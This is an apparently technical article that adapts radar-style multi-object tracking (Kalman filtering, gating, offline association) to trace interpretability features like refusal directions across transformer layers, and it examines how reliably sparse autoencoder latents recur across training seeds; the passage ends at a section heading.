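# Tracking concepts through a neural network's layers with multi-object tracking methods

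## Background: layers, features and what a tracker does

Multi-object tracking is the problem of following several objects through a series of noisy observations without mixing them up. It grew out of aerospace work in the 1960s, when engineers wanted to turn the dots on successive radar sweeps into the paths of particular aircraft, and it is now also used in self-driving cars, oceanography and sports video. Mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field, studies the computations inside neural networks. Its researchers want to trace a concept, meaning a property that people can name, such as refusal or deception, from the layer where it first appears to the layer where it affects the output. At each layer, their tools return many candidates, some of them spurious, and don't show which candidate at layer 12 continues which candidate at layer 11. This problem is similar enough to the radar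 problem that multi-object tracking methods are worth trying.

### How information passes from layer to layer

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both blocks read from the running vector and add their results back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At layer $\ell$ it is the original token vector plus everything that the layers so far have added:

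$$\mathbf{x}_\ell = \mathbf{x}_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} (\mathbf{a}_j + \mathbf{m}_j)$$

where $\mathbf{a}_j$ and $\mathbf{m}_j$ are the outputs of the attention block and the MLP at layer $j$.

The sum makes it conceivable to track a feature from layer to layer. The stream has the same width at every layer (2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google), so one can measure the angle between a direction at layer 9 and a direction at layer 10. What one layer writes also stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads remove information by reading it and writing back its negative, which frees space for other layers. They analyzed toy models of at most two layers, but larger transformers have the same additive structure.

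### What a feature is, and two ways to find one

A feature is a property of the model's internal representation, but the term has no satisfying formal definition. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) counts this lack among the field's most significant open questions. In practice, most researchers treat a feature as a direction in the residual stream. They take the feature to be more strongly present the further the vector extends along that direction. They also suppose that a model holds many more features than its residual stream has dimensions, which can work if only a few features are active on any one token.

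Sharkey and colleagues divide methods for finding features into two kinds. In the first, researchers break the network into parts and then try to work out what each part does. In the second, they start from a concept and look for the part that represents it.

The usual tool for breaking a layer into parts is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a layer's activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. The SAEs that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Gemma Scope* have two parts. The encoder gives each learned unit $j$ an activation $h_j$, and the decoder adds up the units' directions $\mathbf{d}_j$ in proportion to those activations:

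$$h_j = \sigma(\mathbf{e}_j^\top\mathbf{x} + b_j), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_j h_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector on one token, $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the unit's encoder direction, $b_j$ is its bias, and $\mathbf{c}$ is a constant vector. There are many more units than numbers in $\mathbf{x}$, and nearly all of their activations are zero. The function $\sigma$ produces these zeros. In Gemma Scope, it keeps values above a learned threshold and replaces the rest with zero. Each $\mathbf{d}_j$ has length one, and the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is a weighted sum of the few directions with non-zero activations, plus the constant. In matrix form, the encoder directions are the rows of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ and the decoder directions are the columns of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimizes the squared error between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$,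 plus a penalty on the number of non-zero activations.

A latent is one learned unit of an SAE, with an activation on each token and a decoder direction. Lieberum and colleagues use the word to distinguish these units from the features that the model is hypothesized to have. The distinction matters for tracking because one feature may take several latents to cover. Gemma Scope has SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, and the narrowest have about 16,400 latents each. The main release has more than 30 million latents, and Lieberum and colleagues expect many of them to overlap.

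To start from a concept instead, researchers collect examples that show it and examples that do not, and subtract the averages. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) computes a refusal direction this way at a range of layers:

$$\mathbf{r}^{(\ell)} = \boldsymbol{\mu}^{(\ell)} - \boldsymbol{\nu}^{(\ell)}$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}^{(\ell)}$ is the mean activation at layer $\ell$ over examples of refusal and $\boldsymbol{\nu}^{(\ell)}$ the mean over examples without it. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) takes 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, subtracts the means at the last token, and scales the result to length one. The recipes look alike, but one sorts its examples by refusal and the other by the harmfulness of the request. Models sometimes answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, so two directions that share the name "refusal" need not be the same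 thing.

An SAE gives a tracker thousands of unlabelled candidates per layer, while subtraction gives it one labelled candidate at every layer, even those where the model has not yet computed anything related to refusal. With subtraction, the tracker doesn't have to choose between candidates, but it also never gets an empty result that would show the concept is absent.

### A tracker's cycle

*Multitarget Tracking*, a 2015 encyclopedia article by Vo, Mallick and colleagues, describes a single radar scan with five aircraft in range and six detections. Two of the detections each come from a single aircraft, a third covers two aircraft flying too close together for the radar to separate, and the other three are false alarms. The radar misses the fifth aircraft. The tracker receives only the six positions, with no information about what produced them.

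Most trackers process such scans in a repeating cycle. *Towards A COLREGs Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel in a Constrained Channel* (2022) uses a simple version of this cycle for a self-steering boat that must obey the collision rules at sea. The boat's radar completes a scan about every 2.5 seconds, and a separate Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a forecast with a noisy measurement, tracks each vessel.

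Suppose the tracker last estimated that a ship under that radar was 100 meters along the channel, moving at 5 meters per second. It then processes each new scan as follows.

1. Detect. Signal processing reduces the raw radar return to a list of points. This scan has points at 118 and 140 meters.
2. Predict. At its present speed the ship should be at 112.5 meters. Suppose the forecast has a typical error of 4 meters and the radar one of 3 meters. The expected gap between forecast and detection is then $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$ meters.
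3. Gate. The point at 118 lies 1.1 expected gaps from the forecast, and the point at 140 lies 5.5. With a gate, or cutoff, of 3, the tracker drops the second point from consideration for this ship.
4. Associate. Only one candidate is left, so the choice is easy. With many ships it is not, because the nearest detection to one track may also be the nearest to another. Crouse (2018), in *A crash course in basic single-scan target tracking (abridged)*, warns that giving every track its nearest detection leads to needless track loss, and that a practical tracker has to choose the pairings jointly.
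5. Update. The filter moves its estimate part of the way from the forecast to the detection. The fraction is $4^2/(4^2+3^2) = 0.64$, which gives $112.5 + 0.64 \times 5.5 \approx 116.0$ meters, and the typical error falls from 4 meters to 2.4.

Some detections fit no existing track, and some tracks receive no detection. In *Controlled Tracking in Urban Terrain*, a 2018 radar study, an unexplained detection opens a tentative track, which needs two scans to become a working one. The usual rule is to end a track after two scans in a row without a match, but that study instead ends it when the estimated probability that the target exists falls too low. During a short gap in detections, the boat's tracker skips the update and relies on prediction.

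A tracker outputs a set of tracks, each a sequence of detections that it has assigned to the same object. The tracks' labels are arbitrary. Gao, Qi and Wang point out in *Multiple Object Tracking as ID Prediction* that a tracker may number four objects 1, 2, 3, 4 or 8, 5, 7, 3, as long as each object keeps its number from frame to frame. If two objects swap numbers partway through, the tracker has made an identity switch, even if every position it reported was accurate.

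### From frames to layers

Replacing frames with layers gives the following correspondence.

| In a tracker | Across a network's layers |
|---|---|
| Frame: one radar scan or video image | One layer |
| Detection | A latent, or a contrast direction, found at that layer |
| Position | The latent's decoder direction |
| Appearance: color, shape | The latent's activation pattern, meaning the tokens on which it is active and how strongly |
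| Motion from frame to frame | Change in the direction from layer to layer |
| False alarm, or clutter | A spurious latent that matches no feature of the model |
| Missed detection | A feature that is present but has no latent at that layer |
| Track | Latents at successive layers judged to be the same feature |

Position and appearance are separate kinds of evidence in both columns. Decoder directions come straight from the SAE's weights, whereas activation patterns require running the model on a lot of text. The detections can be either every latent in a layer's dictionary, which gives a single set of tracks for the whole model, or only the latents active on a particular token, which gives a new and much sparser set for each token. Mapping the model calls for the whole dictionary, while the active latents are probably the better choice for explaining one particular refusal.

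A limited literature search found no published system that runs a complete tracker over layers. It did find work on the reverse combination, using transformers to track objects in video, which Kamboj (2024) reviews in *The Progression of Transformers from Language to Vision to MOT*. The closest work it found is *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), which links latents in Gemma 2 2B to their most similar counterparts in the previous layer, calls some latents "newborn", and chains the links into graphs that run through the model. But it chooses each link separately, so two latents can have the same predecessor, and no score accumulates along the chain.

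### Where the correspondence is weak

Each layer is one frame, so a tracker has very few frames to work with. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and the 27B model has 46, while the boat's radar completes 26 scans in about a minute. Delays in starting and ending tracks that hardly matter for a radar therefore matter much more here. A tracker that needs two layers to start a track and two more to end it uses about a sixth of the smaller model's layers. The frames are also crowded, since even the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs have about 426,000 latents across those 26 layers.

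A deeper problem is that features, unlike aircraft, are not guaranteed to exist independently of being detected. Information persists in the residual stream, which gives some reason to expect lasting features. But a layer can also combine several old features into a new one, and then it is unclear whether there is a right answer about which old feature continued. Sharkey and colleagues mention some evidence that single representations spread over several layers, in which case it is wrong to assume one detection per layer. A person can check a video tracker against the footage, but a feature can only be examined with the same sort of tool that produced the detections.

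A radar uses one receiver for every scan, but each layer has its own SAE with its own learned dictionary. This is like making each scan with a different radar that has its own calibration and blind spots. Laptev and colleagues begin one of their graphs at latent 14548 of layer 24. Latent 14548 of layer 23 comes from a separate training run, so the shared number doesn't mean the two are related. Raw activations differ in size between layers by orders of magnitude, and Lieberum and colleagues had to rescale them before training. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds that a certified bound on the mismatch between SAE and model grows with depth in two Gemma models, though the bounds are loose. The dictionaries also depend on the text used to train them, so a latent can be missing at one layer because of the SAE rather than the model.

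### Online and offline tracking

A ship's radar has to track online, using only present and past frames, because it must warn of a collision before later scans arrive. An interpretability researcher can store the activations of all 26 layers, return to any of them, and rerun the same input as often as needed. Offline trackers, also called batch trackers, suit this situation better because they use every frame at once. *Deep Learning in Video Multi-Object Tracking* (2019), a survey, reports that online methods tend to do worse because they cannot use later information to repair earlier mistakes.

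*Markov Chain Monte Carlo Multi-Scan Data Association for Sets of Trajectories* (2023) describes the offline task as dividing all the detections from the whole interval into clutter and clusters, with one cluster for each object. Suppose a track reaches layer 12 and two latents at layer 13 fit it equally well. An online tracker that commits at each layer has to guess. An offline tracker can look ahead to layers 14 and 15 and prefer a latent if it is the only one of the two with a plausible successor there. Looking ahead only helps decide which latent continues the track. The network computes forwards, so nothing at layer 14 can have caused what happened at layer 13 in the same pass.

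A developer could still use the tracks in real time by building them once, offline, and having a running monitor look up which latents to read at which layers.

### Why identity matters at a fixed layer

Many practical uses of features involve a single layer. A monitor reads activations at one layer and raises an alarm when a worrying direction is strongly present, and an intervention adds or removes a direction there. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of steering in educational tasks, computes directions for seven traits at every layer. It then intervenes on all seven at one layer per model, about halfway up, because earlier work found middle layers the most effective. This shortcut is sensible, but it assumes that every trait is present in a usable form at that layer.

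This assumption can fail for refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 42-layer chat model, into components and tests the effect of removing each one. The effect of $B_2$ is detectable from layer 9 onward, but that of $B_1$ emerges only at layer 20. Removing $B_1$ at layer 31 also shifts the model's wording from first-person refusals to third-person warnings that a request is dangerous. Intervening on $B_1$ only at layer 9 would therefore have little effect, and doing so only at layer 31 might change the tone of a refusal when the goal was to change whether the model refuses.

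With a reliable track, the developer could see where each component begins and whether the component at layer 31 is the same one as at layer 20. The published results cannot show either, because they cover only layers 9, 20 and 31, which are also the only layers for which Gemma Scope offers SAEs trained on that chat model. These layers are eleven apart, so $B_1$ could start to matter anywhere from layer 10 to layer 20, and the feature acting at layer 31 could be the one from layer 20, altered in between, or a different one that replaced it.

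## Detections: how reliable are the features found at each layer

A missing detection is hard to interpret without knowing how often the sensor misses. If a radar detects a ship on 95% of scans, it will miss a ship that is still there twice in a row only 0.25% of the time, so after two blank scans the ship has probably gone. If it detects the ship on only 60% of scans, it will miss twice in a row 16% of the time, and ending the track would be premature. Engineers therefore give a tracker a sensor model with two main numbers: the probability of detecting an object that is there, and the clutter rate, which is the average number of false alarms per scan. An SAE needs the same two numbers before we can interpret a latent at layer 12 that has no counterpart at layer 13.

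### Detection probability and clutter for latents

Suppose for now that a layer has a definite set of features, each with a direction $\mathbf{f}$, and that an SAE trained there has decoder directions $\mathbf{d}_1, \dots, \mathbf{d}_M$. The SAE detects a feature if at least one latent points nearly the same way:

$$P_D(\mathbf{f}) = \Pr\left(\max_j \cos(\mathbf{f}, \mathbf{d}_j) \ge \tau\right)$$

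The probability is over random seeds, which determine an SAE's initial weights. Researchers often set the threshold $\tau$ at 0.7, which is strict because two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional stream typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Clutter is the number of latents whose cosine with every feature is below $\tau$. Several latents can also match the same feature. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, measures this with a uniqueness score, which is the number of distinct features that are some latent's best match, divided by the number of latents.

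Both definitions require the true features, which are known for artificial data but not for real models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and generated activations with about 20 of them active at a time. They then trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents. When some features were common and most were rare, as in real text, a TopK SAE, which keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each token, recovered 43% of the features, while three other designs recovered 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, so good reconstruction is poor evidence of a high detection probability. The recovery percentages may not carry over to language models, because 3,200 directions are very crowded in 100 dimensions.

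### Estimating both numbers from several seeds

The true features of a real model are unknown, so researchers train several SAEs on the same layer and data, changing only the seed, and check which latents recur. A latent near an easily detected feature should recur in most runs. Clutter should rarely recur, unless training produces the same artifact every time.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) compares SAEs trained on the same MLP in Pythia-160M, a small open model, with 32,768 latents per SAE. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents one-to-one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of latents were shared. In a larger SAE on Llama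 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, 30% were shared.

The pairs fell into two clusters, which Paulo and Belrose call hits and misses. Hits have high similarity and usually similar meanings. In one pair with a similarity of 0.97, both latents respond to adverbs of frequency such as "often". Misses have low similarity and usually unrelated meanings. In one pair with a similarity of 0.10, one latent responds to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and the other to characters inside longer words.

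That latent for country names has a clear and accurate description, so it may be a real feature that the second SAE missed. Two seeds cannot settle this. Take a simple model in which a share $r$ of latents correspond to features, every feature has the same detection probability $p$, and clutter never recurs. The share of latents that recur in a second SAE is then $rp$. A figure of 42% fits $r = 1$ and $p = 0.42$ (no clutter, poor detection) as well as $r = 0.42$ and $p = 1$ (much clutter, perfect detection). More seeds separate the two, because the share that recur in at least one of $n$ further SAEs is

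$$r\left(1 - (1-p)^n\right)$$

With nine SAEs, Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Putting $n = 8$ into the formula gives $r$ and $p$ both near 0.65, so about a third of each dictionary would be clutter and each SAE would detect about two thirds of the features. But the model is too simple, because it predicts that the share of latents found in only one SAE stops falling after about five SAEs, whereas the measured share kept falling slowly. Some features must have a much lower detection probability than others, so some of the 35% are probably real features that SAEs rarely detect. The 35% is best read as an upper limit on clutter under that matching rule.

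A tracker would do better with a separate reliability estimate for each latent. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of them, but few latents were near that average. About 52% were stable, recurring in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%.

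Unstable latents are also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. By these figures, about 3 of the 64 latents active on a typical token are unstable. A tracker that follows only the active latents therefore has less clutter to handle than one that follows the whole dictionary.

Measuring recurrence reveals a failure that the usual quality scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, the stable share fell sharply, but automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly. An SAE also scored well when Korznikov and colleagues froze its decoder directions at random values and trained only the rest. Its interpretability score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE.

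### Why the published figures disagree

Part of the disagreement is over what to count. Paulo and Belrose require the encoder and decoder to agree, while Gerasimov and colleagues look only at the decoder. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue against the pessimistic reading in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, but this is the average cosine similarity over all pairs, not the share of latents that recur.

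Studies also disagree about which SAE designs are more stable. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than the older ReLU type, which limits activity with a penalty instead of a fixed number of active latents, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Song and colleagues found TopK among the most consistent, partly because their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents that lowered the average consistency. Detection probability should therefore be measured with the same SAEs and matching rule that the tracker will use.

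The share of unstable features also depends on the layer. It falls from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10 in GPT-2, and from 4% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18 in Gemma 2 2B. A tracker that assumes one detection probability for the whole network would break too many tracks in the early layers, where a researcher would look for a concept's origin.

Width matters too. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares pairs of SAEs at three widths:

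| Latents per SAE | Matched across seeds | Unmatched | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 42 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 532 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 14,912 | 54.5% |

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a match rate of 93.3% for SAEs with only 15 latents. Widening the dictionary is like lowering a radar's detection threshold, which picks up more real objects but also far more unconfirmed detections. However, the share of unstable features at layer 4 of GPT-2 fell as Gerasimov and colleagues widened the dictionary.

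Latents that fire rarely are less reliable at every width. In the Pythia SAEs of Song and colleagues, the rarest latents, active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million, had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, while the most active had 0.96. Refusals are probably scarce in the general web text on which most SAEs train, so the latents that matter for safety, such as those for refusal, may well be among the less reliable ones.

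### How much training data a reproducible latent needs

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data and compared each SAE with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. They used the same strict rule as Paulo and Belrose. The figures below are for BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the number of active latents across a batch of tokens, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, and a value of 1 means no damage. The loss recovered figures are for the SAE with about 16,000 latents and 80 active per token.

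| Training tokens | Strictly matched to the reference | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 0.979 |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 0.985 |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 0.985 |
| 500 million | (reference) | 0.987 |

Reconstruction loss has nearly leveled off after 5 million training tokens, but almost none of the latents have settled into their final directions by then. Stopping training at that point would produce a sensor whose detections are unreliable even though it reconstructs well.

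A looser rule, which counts a latent as matched when the encoder and decoder pairings agree on its partner, can make features look more reliable than they are. At 5 million tokens, the pairings already agreed for 67% of latents, but the average decoder cosine was only 0.45. Latents matched this way can also differ in meaning. In one example from a ReLU SAE, a latent for medical topics was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code.

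These runs may not be fully independent. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the latent has the same number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights. If they did, runs with separate seeds might agree even less. More training data does not eliminate unstable features either. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share leveled off at about 8%.

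### Tracking a subspace instead of a direction

A latent that never recurs across seeds can still carry real information. If several features lie in one plane, for example, an SAE can describe that plane with many different sets of directions, and the seed may determine which set it learns. Each direction then looks like clutter, although the plane is the same for every seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 80 features spread over 32 dimensions and 20 more confined to a plane. SAEs with different seeds nearly always recovered the first group. Latents for the second group recurred only about 25% of the time. They ran this test to explain a pattern that they had already measured in GPT-2. Let $X_s$ be the matrix of unstable decoder directions from seed $s$, and let $P_a$ be the projection onto the main dimensions of the unstable directions from seed $a$. The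 share of one seed's unstable directions that the other seed's subspace captures is

$$\frac{\lVert P_a X_s \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_s \rVert_F^2}$$

where the squared norm is the sum of all squared entries. This share was nearly as high between seeds as within one seed. The unstable latents were individually unrepeatable but together covered much the same region. That is evidence for the mechanism, though it doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

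A tracker could give a group of unstable latents one track whose position is a subspace, much as a radar gives one detection for two aircraft flying close together. It would then no longer report a break or an identity switch when two SAEs learn different axes for the same region. However, the track would not show which pattern inside the region is present.

The region that Gerasimov and colleagues found is also too large to track as one object. Its effective dimension is roughly 450 to 500, about 59–65% of GPT-2's 768. A random subspace of 460 dimensions captures 60% of a typical vector's squared length, so two layers could appear to share the region by chance. A practical version would have to divide the region into much smaller parts and compare each with random subspaces of the same size.

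For many purposes the tracker could leave out the unstable latents. Removing them damaged GPT-2's predictions far less than removing stable latents, even though four times as many were removed. Their descriptions also concern spelling more often, with 39% mentioning a substring compared with 11% for stable latents. Leaving them out could lose a rare but important concept, though, if it falls in the unstable group.

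### Contrast directions as detections

Subtraction always returns exactly one contrast direction per layer, so there is no clutter in the usual sense of extra false detections, but every layer yields a detection even if the concept is absent there.

Chance alone is enough to produce a direction. If two sets of $n$ and $m$ prompts come from the same distribution, with covariance $\Sigma$, the squared length of the difference between their averages is still, in expectation,

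$$\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

Scaling the difference to length one, as some refusal studies do, then discards the length that would have shown it to be noise. Two checks help and take little compute. One is to split the prompts in half, compute a direction from each half and measure the cosine between them, which serves the same purpose as training an SAE with a second seed. The other is to shuffle the labels many times and see whether the real difference is longer than those computed from shuffled labels.

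A direction that passes both checks reliably separates the prompts, but the model may not use it. Harmful and harmless prompts contain different words, so their averages will differ even at the earliest layers. When Korznikov and colleagues tested how well single latents or small groups picked out concepts such as sentiment, SAEs with random directions scored 0.69, against 0.72 for trained ones, so a concept can be readable from a direction that has no special role in the model. The contrast method is therefore good for carrying a label from layer to layer, but it is poor at showing where a track should begin or end.

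### When a match between layers fails

Even if a feature passes from layer 12 to layer 13 unchanged, the SAE at layer 13 detects it only with probability $P_D$. If $P_D$ is 0.75, a quarter of attempts to continue the track will fail. Over five layers, assuming independent misses, 24% of such tracks would survive unbroken, compared with 77% if $P_D$ were 0.95. A failed match may therefore reflect differences between two separately trained dictionaries, so a raw count of failed matches is a poor measure of how fast features change.

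Comparing matching across layers with matching across seeds at one layer can separate the two causes. The literature search found no single published study that makes the full comparison, but its parts are all standard.

1. Train several SAEs at layer 12 and several at layer 13, with the same data, width and sparsity but different initial weights.
2. Match latents between seeds at layer 12, and again at layer 13. These rates show how often matching fails when the layer is the same.
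3. Match latents from layer 12 to layer 13 between SAEs with different seeds, using the same rule and threshold.
4. Repeat the matching with shuffled partners or random decoder directions, to see how many matches arise by chance.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) used both controls from the last step on single layers of image models. It tested whether removing either latent in a pair changed the output in a similar way. 12–70% of real matches passed this test, and no control pairs did.

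As a constructed example, suppose 70% of latents match between seeds at each layer and 56% match from layer 12 to layer 13. If features persist independently of how easy they are to detect, about $0.56/0.70 = 80\%$ of them continue. Of the 44 percentage points of failed matches, 30 would have occurred with no change in the model, and only 14 need an explanation in terms of the model. The independence assumption is doubtful, since prominent features may be both easier to detect and longer-lived. It is safer to make the comparison latent by latent:

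| Recurs in other seeds at layer 12 | Matches in SAEs at layer 13 | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| In nearly all | In nearly all | The feature continues |
| In nearly all | In almost none | The model changed or dropped the feature, or layer 13 represents it in a form that its SAEs split up |
| In nearly all | In some | The feature probably continues, but the SAEs at layer 13 often miss it |
| In almost none | In almost none | The failed match says nothing about the model |

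The nearest published evidence comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained 21 SAEs at each layer of GPT-2. Stable latents were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match in the next layer at a cosine similarity of 0.7. This fits the idea that many failed matches come from the SAEs, but we would see the same result if stable features lasted for more layers.

Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind interpretability team that the weights of every SAE in Gemma Scope were initialized from the same random seed. They warn that earlier success in aligning latents between Gemma 2 layers probably depends on this. The same caution applies to the flow graphs of Laptev and colleagues. Latents with the same number at neighboring layers may also be related after all, through their shared initialization.

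Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder directions tend to stay near their initial values during training. If two latents start from the same direction, each keeps a cosine of 0.85 to it, and they otherwise drift independently, their cosine to each other is about $0.85^2 \approx 0.72$. That passes the usual threshold even if they now represent different things.

Two runs with different seeds are not always independent. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports that after retraining with a new seed and data order, more than 99.5% of latents still had their best match at the same index. Random starting weights would scramble the indices, so those runs presumably started from a common dictionary. A same-layer control built on such runs would make the SAEs look far more reliable than they are, and nearly every failed match in tracking would then be attributed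 to the model rather than to the SAEs.

The full control is practical for a few layers. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100, a data-center GPU, to train each SAE. At that rate, five seeds would take about 120 GPU-hours for two layers and about 1,560 for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. The extra SAEs can also improve the detections. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several seeds, removed near-duplicates, kept the ones that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable latents.

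## Predicting a feature at the next layer and measuring the match

To decide whether a latent at layer 13 continues a track from layer 12, a tracker must predict where the track should be and measure how far the latent is from that prediction. In radar tracking, the Kalman filter does both. The filter makes several assumptions about how objects move and how sensors err, and measurements on language models from 2025 and 2026 show that some of these assumptions fail between layers.

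### The Kalman filter and its gate

The filter describes each object by a state vector $\mathbf{s}$. For the ship in the earlier example, the state is its position and speed. One equation describes how the state changes from frame $k-1$ to frame $k$, and another describes what the sensor reports:

$$\mathbf{s}_k = F\mathbf{s}_{k-1} + \mathbf{w}, \qquad \mathbf{w} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, Q)$$

$$\mathbf{z}_k = H\mathbf{s}_k + \mathbf{v}, \qquad \mathbf{v} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, R)$$

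The matrix $F$ is the motion model. For the ship, it advances the position by 2.5 seconds of travel at the current speed. The matrix $H$ picks out the part of the state that the sensor measures. The random terms $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ stand for unmodelled movement and sensor error, and the covariance matrices $Q$ and $R$ give their typical sizes.

The filter keeps an estimate $\hat{\mathbf{s}}$ and a covariance $P$, which records how uncertain the estimate is. In the predict step it moves the estimate forward and increases the uncertainty:

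$$\hat{\mathbf{s}}^- = F\hat{\mathbf{s}}, \qquad P^- = FPF^\top + Q$$

When a detection $\mathbf{z}$ arrives, the filter computes the gap $\mathbf{y}$ between detection and forecast, and the covariance $S$ that this gap should have:

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{z} - H\hat{\mathbf{s}}^-, \qquad S = HP^-H^\top + R$$

The gate then accepts the detection as a candidate only if

$$\mathbf{y}^\top S^{-1}\mathbf{y} \le \gamma$$

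The square root of the left side is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the gap in units of its expected size. In the ship example $S$ is $4^2 + 3^2 = 25$, so a gate of 3 expected gaps means $\gamma = 9$. If the tracker assigns the detection to the track, the update step moves the estimate towards it:

$$K = P^-H^\top S^{-1}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{s}} \leftarrow \hat{\mathbf{s}}^- + K\mathbf{y}, \qquad P \leftarrow (I - KH)P^-$$

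The gain $K$ is the 0.64 by which the ship's estimate moved.

The simplest state for a feature is a unit vector in the residual stream. The detection is a latent's decoder direction, so $H$ is the identity. $R$ is the SAE's error in learning the direction, which one can estimate by training with several seeds. $Q$ is the change between layers that $F$ does not predict.

The full gate is impractical at this size. In a stream of 2,304 dimensions, $S$ has about 2.7 million distinct entries to estimate. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, a study of where in a network concepts become separable, avoids the Mahalanobis distance for this reason and divides by one overall scale instead. If a tracker does the same, the gate becomes a limit on ordinary distance, and for vectors of length one

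$$\lVert \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b} \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b})$$

The usual cosine threshold of 0.7 is therefore a gate at a squared distance of 0.6, with the same width for every latent.

A constructed example shows what a filter would do differently. Suppose a latent's decoder directions in SAEs trained from two seeds have a cosine of 0.97. Their squared distance is 0.06, or 0.03 of error from each SAE. Suppose also that the feature's direction changes by a squared distance of 0.08 from one layer to the next. The forecast then has an error of 0.11, and the expected squared gap is 0.14, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.93. A match at the usual threshold of 0.7 would have a squared gap of 0.6, more than four times the expected value, so the threshold is loose for this latent. The gain is $0.11/0.14 \approx 0.79$, so the filter mostly follows the newest latent, and the forecast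 and the gate help more here than the smoothing.

The textbook way to set $\gamma$, which is to choose the value that 99% of correct detections would pass if the errors were Gaussian, does not work in so many dimensions. With 2,304 independent errors of equal variance, the total error has almost the same length every time. In the example, the 99% gate would fall at a cosine of 0.925, barely below the expected 0.93, and would reject many good matches because real latents vary much more than that. A safer gate is the cosine that nearly all trusted pairs reach, measured separately for latents that recur across seeds and latents that do not.

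### Persistence and growth

In the simplest motion model, nothing changes between layers, so $F$ is the identity. The residual connection is one reason to expect this. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports a cosine similarity above 0.95 between the whole residual vectors at neighboring late layers, and takes this as a sign that the later layer of each pair adds little new information.

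A high cosine similarity between the stream before and after a layer is weak evidence about any one feature. Even at a cosine of 0.95, the layer could have added a perpendicular vector about a third as long as the stream. If the stream has length 100 and a feature contributes a vector of length 5, the layer could erase that feature and write several new ones while the cosine stayed above 0.95.

The stream also tends to get longer as layers add to it. This affects how strongly a feature is present, but not a direction scaled to length one. A feature written once with strength 5 makes up 5% of a stream of length 100 and 2.5% of a stream of length 200. Each block normalizes its input, so later blocks receive the feature at half the strength even though nothing has removed it. A tracker that includes strength in the state should divide it by the stream's typical length at each layer, or put a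 growth factor for each layer into $F$.

### Rotation

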